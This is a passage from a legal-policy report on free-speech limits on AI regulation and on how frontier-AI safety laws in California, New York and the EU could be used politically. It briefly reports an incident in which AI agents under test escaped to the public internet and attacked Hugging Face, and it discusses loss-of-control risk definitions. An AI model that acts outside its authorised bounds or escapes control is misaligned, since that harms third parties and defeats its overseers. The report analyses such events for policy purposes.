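Legal penalties need a pass mark, which is much harder to justify. If the law required 90% on Anthropic's test, GPT-5.5 would have narrowly passed in May 2026, and a slightly stricter grader could have failed it. Random disagreements between graders would largely average out over 1,350 pairs, but a consistent difference over what counts as a refusal would not. OpenAI could also point to another test on which the model did better. A court would then have to decide which definition of neutrality applied, and OpenAI could not have known the answer when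 it trained the model.

The FTC could more easily punish a company that advertised a score its model never achieved, since it could treat this like any other specific false claim.

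## What does free-speech law allow governments to require of AI?

The First Amendment would be a bigger obstacle than inconsistent scores to an American law that punished developers for failing a neutrality test. It forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and courts apply it to states and cities as well as to Congress. It does not bind private companies, so a developer may give its chatbot whatever politics it likes. The constitutional question arises only when officials try to change those politics.

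### How courts test a rule

A court first decides whether a rule regulates speech at all. The Supreme Court explained in 2006 that a law aimed at conduct may incidentally restrict some words. Its example was a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". A few kinds of speech, such as fraud, defamation and incitement to imminent violence, have little or no protection.

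If the rule restricts protected speech, the court asks whether it depends on what someone says. A ban on discussing elections does, so it is content-based, but a limit on noise at night is not. A rule that orders a speaker to say something specific usually also counts as content-based. Judges are most suspicious of rules that depend on the speaker's viewpoint, such as a ban on criticising the president.

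The answers determine how much the government must prove. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests for rules that compel speech, two of them named after Supreme Court cases.

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Rules based on content or viewpoint | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass. |
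| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. |
| *Zauderer* | Compelled disclosures in commerce | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass. |

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer whose advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. It reasoned that a business has little interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells.

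The government has more freedom when it is the customer, which is why Rozenshtein thought the "woke AI" order probably constitutional. But the law limits what it can demand in return for its money. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal funds to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Officials also generally may not end a contract to punish the contractor for its opinions.

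### Video games and social media feeds

The Supreme Court has not ruled on chatbots, so lawyers argue from its decisions on older media. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas and that a new medium gets the same protection as an old one. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, considers the decision a safeguard against lawmakers who want weaker protection for new technologies. However, people wrote the dialogue in those games, and nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

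A closer case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and ranks posts under its own content rules, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of opinions. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour also count as expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still expresses a view if it lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful.

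Lower courts are still working out how far this protection goes. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose treated blocking posts as protected speech but recommending them as unprotected, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticised the ruling.

A developer that writes instructions on how its model should discuss abortion resembles a platform with content rules. A left lean that comes only from training data is harder to describe as anyone's opinion. *Moody* therefore gives the strongest protection to deliberate steering, which is what the "woke AI" order and the FTC's proposal target.

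### Are a chatbot's words speech?

One of the first American judges to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech put off deciding. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, writing that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She limited that conclusion to "this stage" of the case, and she let the companies rely on their users' right to receive information. The parties later settled, so she never ruled on whether the output was speech.

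Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, thinks the First Amendment obviously protects AI output, mainly because of the rights of readers. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people tell the post office if they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. At a September 2026 panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold added that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he is dead and has no constitutional rights himself. He also argues that developers express themselves when they choose training data or decide how firmly a model should contradict its users. Without protection, he warns, a state could order models to avoid discussing Gaza or to call diversity programmes toxic.

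TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued the opposite in a brief in *Garcia*. The clinic said that a language model generates text statistically, without intending to express anything, and that copyright law already denies protection to works that no human made. It also warned that free-speech protection would prevent courts and legislatures from dealing with the harms these models cause. Bhardwaj (2026) shares the concern about accountability in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*.

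The argument about intent does not refute Barthold's point that readers can learn from a text regardless of what produced it. The argument about accountability is more serious. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman prepare and argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her lawsuit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

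Book publishers can be liable for harm that results from their books. In 1997 a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. But in 1991 another appeals court rejected a suit by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and eaten poisonous mushrooms. AI developers do not intend to help murderers, so if courts treated AI answers exactly like books, many victims would lose their suits, as the mushroom eaters did.

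Conway tried to avoid this by letting the mother sue over the app's design features, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas expressed in it. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) calls this distinction illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. Goldman was still uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive messages that had allegedly led to the listener's death.

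Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at the September panel, saying that some of what developers do is expressive, a lot of it is not, and the two are hard to tell apart. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked how free-speech law could apply to an AI agent that buys someone the wrong airline ticket. A single product can both write an essay and spend money, so courts will probably have to consider its functions separately.

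### Compelled reports and xAI's California suit

Frontier AI laws consist mostly of disclosure duties, so their legality depends heavily on how courts treat compelled reports. California required social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech, racism, misinformation and similar material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked those reports under strict scrutiny. It suggested that a state could make companies publish their existing policies, but not make them report on politically charged categories chosen by the state.

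Another Ninth Circuit decision from 2024 is more worrying for safety laws. The court blocked a requirement that companies report on the risks their online services pose to children, because it made them give opinions about which content was harmful. Courts have also struck down required cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because researchers disputed the risk, although the Ninth Circuit upheld a required notice about radiation from mobile phones.

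xAI is now testing these precedents. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, whether it contains personal information and whether the developer cleaned or modified it. xAI argued that the state was trying to influence its models' opinions by exposing the data behind them.

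On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found no sign in the statute of a plan to censor models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI had cited a passage about biased data, but it came from a trade union federation that supported the bill. Bernal accepted that some customers would use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but said they were entitled to do so.

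Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for the government to meet, since the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, for example by showing that such summaries are of little use to consumers.

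xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where outside groups filed briefs in July 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the law to a list of ingredients and asks the court to apply *Zauderer*. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can break the large companies' control over information about their own systems. The comparison with ingredients is a good one for the sources and size of a dataset. It fits less well where a developer has to explain why it modified the data, because the answer may involve a judgement about what was wrong with it.

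### Fake nudes and election parodies

Minnesota's law on "nudification" restricts output much more directly. It bars companies from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. All but one of the 198 legislators who voted supported it. The state attorney general cited an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

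xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It did not defend the images, and said that its image generator has "rigorous protections" against making them. Its complaint is that the law covers too much. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) explains that the ban does not depend on consent, so it could apply to someone who edits a picture of themselves. Each violation can cost the company $500,000. The ACLU of Minnesota had supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final one for failing to balance free speech against victims' rights. A narrower law could well survive, because Minnesota's supreme court has upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images without consent, even under strict scrutiny.

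Minnesota replied that xAI had brought a kind of challenge that is hard to win. A company that asks a court to strike down an entire law on free-speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Moody*. Minnesota can point to many constitutional uses because its law covers images of children and of adults who never consented.

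No court has yet explained its view of the merits of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI an injunction on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)).

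The First Amendment protects political deepfakes more than sexual ones, because satire of candidates is close to the centre of what it covers. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, challenged two California laws on election deepfakes. One of them, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive content. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025)). He therefore did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. Later that month he struck down the other law, AB 2839, on First Amendment grounds.

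*Kohls v. Bonta* protects people who use AI to make political content, but it does not establish that a developer can design a model's political leanings free of government control. Section 230 may not cover text that a company's own model generates.

### Pressure without a rule

Two 2024 Supreme Court decisions set the limits on jawboning. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing speech for them. The National Rifle Association had plausibly alleged that a New York regulator did this by offering insurers leniency if they dropped the group. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court dismissed a case about federal pressure on social media companies without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The users who sued could not show that officials had probably caused the removal of their posts, since the platforms had their own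 reasons to remove them.

*Murthy* would be an even bigger problem for chatbot users. Users can notice that a post has been deleted, but they may never know that a developer retrained its model after a call from an official. The developer would know and could sue under *Vullo*, but a company that needs contracts or approvals from the same government has good reason to stay quiet.

### Five rules compared

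These precedents suggest how courts would treat five rules that governments have adopted or proposed. The table covers only free-speech objections, and no court has ruled on any of the five as applied to a frontier model.

| Rule | What it mainly regulates | Free-speech outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Compelled speech | Fairly safe, if it asks for facts |
| Report incidents to an agency | Compelled factual speech | Safe |
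| Test for help with bioweapons | Conduct | Safe, but a duty to block answers is less certain |
| Prevent disparate impact in hiring | Conduct | Safe for hiring decisions, doubtful for a chatbot's general answers |
| Be ideologically neutral | Viewpoint | Almost certainly invalid as a general law, probably valid as a purchasing term |

The Ninth Circuit thought a state could make companies publish their existing policies, and a safety plan written in a company's own words resembles those policies. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's frontier AI law to securities regulation, in which companies disclose information and the public judges it. A requirement to assess catastrophic risk is more open to legal challenge because companies must give an opinion on a disputed scientific question, much like the child-safety reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked. However, those reports were about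 harmful content that other people had posted, and a plan for preventing the theft of a model has little to do with censorship. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, connect each disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

Incident reports are easier to defend because they describe events that have already happened. Under SB 53, companies send them to the state's emergency office, so they do not have to tell their customers anything. The requirement's constitutionality would be doubtful if "incident" included an answer that officials considered misinformation.

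Requiring developers to run a laboratory test does not restrict what their model can say to the public. A law that also made them block dangerous answers would regulate content, and a court might apply strict scrutiny. Preventing mass murder is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether the rule was narrow enough. A ban on discussing virology would fail that test, but one limited to step-by-step help with growing and spreading a pathogen might survive.

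Software that ranks applicants is part of a hiring decision, so a rule about it mainly regulates conduct. xAI argued in its Colorado suit that preventing disparate impact would force it to change its model's message, but the court has not ruled on that argument. The argument would be much stronger against a rule that covered everything a general chatbot says. Resolving the free-speech question would not settle whether adjusting results by race violates equal protection.

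A general duty of neutrality would change private speech to improve the balance of opinion, which *Moody* forbids. *Red Lion* is unlikely to justify it, because that decision depended on the shortage of broadcast frequencies. A neutrality requirement in a federal contract is easier to defend if the developer remains free to sell a different model to everyone else. Courts disagree about whether the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was a legitimate choice of supplier or retaliation.

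### When speech rights obstruct safety rules

A speech right broad enough to invalidate every content mandate could also invalidate some rules on catastrophic risk, and licensing would be the most vulnerable. If releasing a model is like publishing a book, requiring a licence is a prior restraint (an official veto before publication), which American courts almost never allow. Barthold accepts that states can regulate product safety but says calling a model a product changes nothing, because a book is a product too.

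Even so, courts have sometimes allowed the government to restrict speech for national security reasons. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful activities.

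Rules meant to prevent loss of control of AI are less vulnerable to free-speech challenges, because they mostly concern what a system does, such as breaking into a computer or copying itself to another server, rather than what it tells people. But if courts treat every training decision as expression, a developer could challenge even a requirement to train its model to accept being shut down. A court could avoid that result by protecting the answers people read and treating an agent's actions as conduct. Instructions for making a weapon would still be a hard case, since they are both information and practical help.

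### Europe

European law also protects free expression but lets governments restrict it for more reasons. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that are set out in law and "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as public safety, health and the protection of other people's reputations. Judges ask whether a restriction is proportionate, and have upheld convictions for Holocaust denial that American courts would overturn. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess their effects on elections and public debate, a duty that would be hard to defend in the United States after *X Corp.* The AI Act requires labels on deepfakes, with a lighter duty for satire and art. An EU rule on catastrophic risk is therefore less likely than an American one to fail on free-speech grounds, but European developers who object to a content mandate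 can also count on less protection.

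## Can rules on catastrophic risk be written so that they resist political use?

Courts can strike down a content mandate, but often only after a company has been subject to it for months. Legislators can act earlier, by giving officials powers that are hard to use against opinions. A practical way to judge a law is to ask what an official who dislikes a developer's politics could do with it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models all address catastrophic risk, but they would give such an official very different amounts of power.

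| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | The same | "Systemic risk", with no figures |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
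| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a state financial regulator | European AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Duties affecting ordinary answers | None | None | Possibly, through "harmful manipulation" |

### California's SB 53

In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident in which a model does one of three things. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much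 the same form elsewhere. A false answer about an election fits none of these categories, even if many people read it.

Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Every frontier developer must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A company might list a ban on political campaigning among these restrictions, but the law doesn't require it to adopt any particular restriction.

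Suppose California's attorney general is angry about how a chatbot discusses abortion. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the suit would have to show that the developer withheld a required document, failed to report an incident, broke its own plan or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its plan. The chatbot's answers on abortion would be irrelevant. The attorney general could still sue that developer over a real violation while ignoring the same violation by other developers. But the largest fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, so the threat would put little pressure on a company of that size.

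The ban on misleading statements comes closest to regulating political argument. People disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and an attorney general might sue a company for playing down the danger. The law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which should cover most opinions in that debate.

State officials also have little power to widen the law themselves. The Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies fall under the law, and the department can only recommend changes.

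### New York's RAISE Act

New York rewrote RAISE before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law, which applies from 1 January 2027, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of its duties, but gives the regulator much more power.

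New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules "as needed" and to consider further reporting or publication requirements that it thinks would help safety and transparency. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office" before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

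This falls short of licensing, because the law gives the office no power to reject a developer whose model it dislikes. But a hostile official could require developers to explain how they train models to discuss contested subjects, and justify the demand as transparency. A developer could argue in court that the demand had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. After a hearing, the office could fine a developer that refused to file $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A large developer could easily pay that, but it might worry more about being publicly accused of operating illegally.

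The choice of regulator is another reason for caution. *NRA v. Vullo* arose from allegations that the same department pressured insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. The case does not show how the department's AI office will behave, but a closed list of required information would have given the office less discretion.

### The EU code and "harmful manipulation"

The European Commission describes the EU code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign it must still meet the act's duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

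The act defines systemic risk partly by foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", and sets no minimum number of deaths. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, a company must decide whether each risk is acceptable under criteria it has set and justified. If a risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and assess it again. Independent evaluators must usually test the model too.

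Companies must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include discrimination, false or hateful content, and threats to democratic processes and to freedom of expression. Officials could use that list to argue for either more content moderation or less.

The code's provision on harmful manipulation is the one most likely to be used politically. The code defines such manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. The danger is serious, because a model that can hold millions of tailored conversations could run a covert influence campaign. But any popular chatbot reaches a large population, and persuasion can rely on true statements. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers on migration could call them a distortion of voters' beliefs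 and ask the company how it planned to address the problem.

The definition makes this harder by requiring that the distortion be strategic and that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. An ordinary political lean should not meet the second requirement, because older and weaker models have one too. But the code also calls for "purposive interpretation" as AI develops, and for precaution where scientific data are incomplete. Both would help a regulator who wanted to read the category broadly.

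Google DeepMind (2026) tests for manipulation without scoring political opinions. Its safety framework tracks models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Its study measured people's attitudes and behaviour after they used deliberately steered models, and compared the results with a baseline that used no AI. This kind of test can measure how much a model changes people's minds, whichever direction they move. However, a model that talked people out of a false belief about vaccines would also score highly, so somebody still has to decide which changes are harmful. Limiting the category of manipulation to deception and hidden identity would remove much of that judgement, but would miss a model that manipulated people with true statements.

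Changing the code would not remove the issue from European law, because the AI Act separately bans certain manipulative techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* finds that this ban has a high threshold but includes "some highly subjective elements", and that it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate.

The European regulator can also impose much heavier penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. It could appeal to the EU's courts, but it might change its model instead. Of the three texts, the EU code is therefore the most exposed to political use.

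One provision of the code could instead help expose informal pressure. It requires each signatory to describe whether, and by what process, governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to develop, release or use a model. It does not, however, require a record of each request.

### What the laws had produced by late 2026

In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 with its latest releases. The group said the company had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law was meant for disputes like this one, about a company's own commitments on catastrophic risk.

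In a more serious event in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Under SB 53, if an attack injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

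The attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the attack anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November. The front page of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The lawsuit concerns a cyberattack, not political answers, but it shows that a narrow AI law does not limit an attorney general who can use broader laws. Missouri's attorney general likewise needed no AI law to demand records about a chatbot's ranking of presidents.

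Other critics think SB 53 gives officials too little information to enforce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This dependence also slightly increases the risk of political use, because an official who acts on tips has more freedom to choose targets than one who checks every developer on a schedule. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

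In Europe, the code has mainly produced private discussions. The European Commission says its AI Office has received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It says these dialogues remain its preferred first step. After the Hugging Face attack, a business group quoted by Tech Policy Press complained that Europe's response had been "silence". Private talks may fix problems faster than a formal investigation, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials have also brought up a model's answers to political questions.

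### Disclosure, testing, licensing and duties of care

The same official would have different opportunities under each kind of duty.

| Duty | What a hostile official could do | What would limit the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Demand more documents, or pursue one developer's late paperwork | A closed list of required information |
| Mandatory testing | Add political questions or choose sympathetic testers | A list in the statute of dangers to test for |
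| Licensing | Delay a release until the developer changes its model | Deadlines, published reasons and fast appeals |
| Open-ended duty of care | Call a disliked answer a harm and sue | A duty limited to defined catastrophes |

Licensing gives officials the most leverage, because they can seriously harm a developer through delay alone, without having to win a case. Disclosure rules give them the least, but also do the least to stop a careless company. Mandatory testing gives officials little leverage as long as the subject of the tests stays fixed, but China's test shows how much can change when officials control the list of questions.

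How easily a duty of care can be put to political use depends more on the kind of harm it covers than on how vague its standard is. The original RAISE bill required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks, but only risks of disasters that would kill more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Officials would have had wide discretion over which precautions to require, but almost no power over the opinions an AI system expresses. Senator Blackburn's draft duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users would be much easier to use politically, because an official could call an offensive or misleading answer harmful.

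### Design choices and their costs

A narrow definition based on physical harm is the best protection against political use, but it can miss events like the Hugging Face attack. Legislators could close that gap by adding a specific kind of event instead of a vaguer kind of harm. For example, the EU code makes companies report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, with no minimum amount of damage, and this requirement clearly doesn't cover an AI's answer about an election.

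Legislators could also forbid officials to use any power under the law to reward or punish an opinion that a model expresses. Neither American law contains such a clause. With one, a court could stop a political demand without first deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. The clause would need careful wording. Blackburn's draft uses "viewpoint discrimination" to mean bias in a company's model, and a ban on that would invite officials to police opinions. Developers might also invoke the clause against legitimate rules, for example by claiming that a ban on weapons instructions punishes a belief in free information. The clause would also depend on the courts. Early radio law banned censorship, but Robert Shuler still lost his licence.

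Independent verifiers would put expert judgements at some distance from politicians. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating them. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly lets developers operate without an audit, although Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, calls this a compliance requirement. Developers would still have some reason to get an audit, because one that meets the state's standards would be relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

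Officials could still pressure the verifiers. SB 813 refers to the "risks posed by an AI system or model" without limiting them to catastrophes, so an agency could designate verifiers who look for political slant. The agency must also set procedures for suspending verifiers, including for conduct that casts doubt on their "objectivity". Because the audits are voluntary, the damage such decisions could do to developers is limited. If audits became compulsory, as they are in Illinois, the power to choose verifiers would matter much more.

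Verifiers also need to be independent of developers, which is expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. SB 813 lets developers pay verifiers at market rates but bans fees that depend on the result. Public funding would make verifiers less dependent on developers but more dependent on the government.

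*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for governments to license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI developers. A developer could leave a regulator it considered politically biased. But it could also leave one it found too strict, so the government would have to check that competition did not make regulators lenient.

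SB 53 already protects developers by requiring the attorney general to prove a violation in court before collecting a penalty. But a lawsuit can take months, which is too slow to stop a model that is attacking computers now. A law could let officials order an emergency stop for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend it.

Expiry dates would make legislators examine how officials had used a power before renewing it. But a deadlocked legislature could let a useful law lapse, and a majority that wanted a political test could make one a condition of renewal.

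Separate laws for discrimination and catastrophic risk would keep a dispute about one from disabling the other. This could have happened in Colorado if its law had also covered catastrophic risk. SB 53 and RAISE follow the separate approach. Mills reports that Connecticut's 2026 law instead combines hiring software, companion chatbots, frontier models and synthetic content. A combined bill can attract more supporters, and separate laws may mean more agencies and some duplicated paperwork. But officials can assess whether a model can help build a weapon without having authority over hiring software.

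### The critics and their critics

Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein accept that AI could cause large-scale disasters, but they opposed state bills meant to prevent them. Salib summarises their case in a June 2025 Lawfare article. Frazier objected that New York's original RAISE bill used ambiguous terms, that its fines might be too small for large companies and too big for small ones, that there might not be enough auditors, and that the state's attorney general would use limited resources badly. Ball and Rozenshtein had made similar objections to California's SB 1047, and added that one state's view of acceptable risk might not represent the country's. None of these objections is mainly about political bias, but a hostile official would need vague terms and selective enforcement to use a safety law for political ends.

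Salib replied that such objections apply to almost any law. He argued that RAISE and SB 1047 were better drafted than most AI bills, so defeating them would probably lead to a worse law or none. He did not expect a federal safety law soon and saw no reason to think Congress would write a better one.

The critics were right that New York could improve its bill. The amended RAISE dropped the duty to take "appropriate" safeguards and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. But the amendments also removed the original's only direct duty to prevent disasters, and because they added a rulemaking power, much of the uncertainty is now about the regulator's duties rather than the company's. Salib was right that other states might copy a moderate law instead of writing incompatible ones, and Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December 2026. His argument is strongest for narrow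 bills, and it would not justify accepting a broad power over "harmful" content just because the alternative was no law.

In the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*, the philosopher Michael Gregory warns that the government itself may be the threat. He argues that authoritarian governments often control technology by discrediting its safeguards, without censoring anything directly. Once officials have called a safeguard "woke", they can present its removal as a correction instead of a loss of safety. He concludes that giving regulators more authority does not necessarily protect citizens.

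Gregory's main example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials used contracts and a security designation rather than a safety law. The dispute is good evidence that a government can punish a developer for keeping a safeguard, but weak evidence that a law like SB 53 would make this easier. His point about labels applies more widely, because if people dismiss all safety work as ideology, even testing whether a model can help with biological weapons becomes harder to defend. Supporters of safety rules make that dismissal easier when they also label disputed decisions about political content as "safety".

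### What drafting cannot prevent

A legislature can always change a law. New York rewrote RAISE within months of its signing, and a later majority could add "misinformation" to the definition of catastrophic risk the same way. Amendments can also improve a law. In September 2026 Newsom ordered agencies to recommend new safety measures, and Mills expects these to extend incident reports to cases where developers lose control of a model. Long-established systems also change with politics. Mehta notes that in 2023 American officials tightened the process for deciding which financial firms need stricter supervision, then in 2026 proposed partly reversing the change.

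Officials can also apply pressure without invoking a specific law. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). An attorney general has good reason to say this after a serious cyberattack, but could also say it after a chatbot gives an unwelcome answer about a governor. A law could require officials to record their requests to developers and publish them after a delay. That would deter some pressure, but an official could still make a request by telephone without recording it.

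A safety law cannot stop the government from using its purchasing power to pressure developers. Hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead. Gregory compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that both keep their safeguards but fears the other will drop them and win the contract. Congress could require agencies to publish the terms they demand and their reasons for excluding a supplier, though some of the most important military contracts would stay secret.
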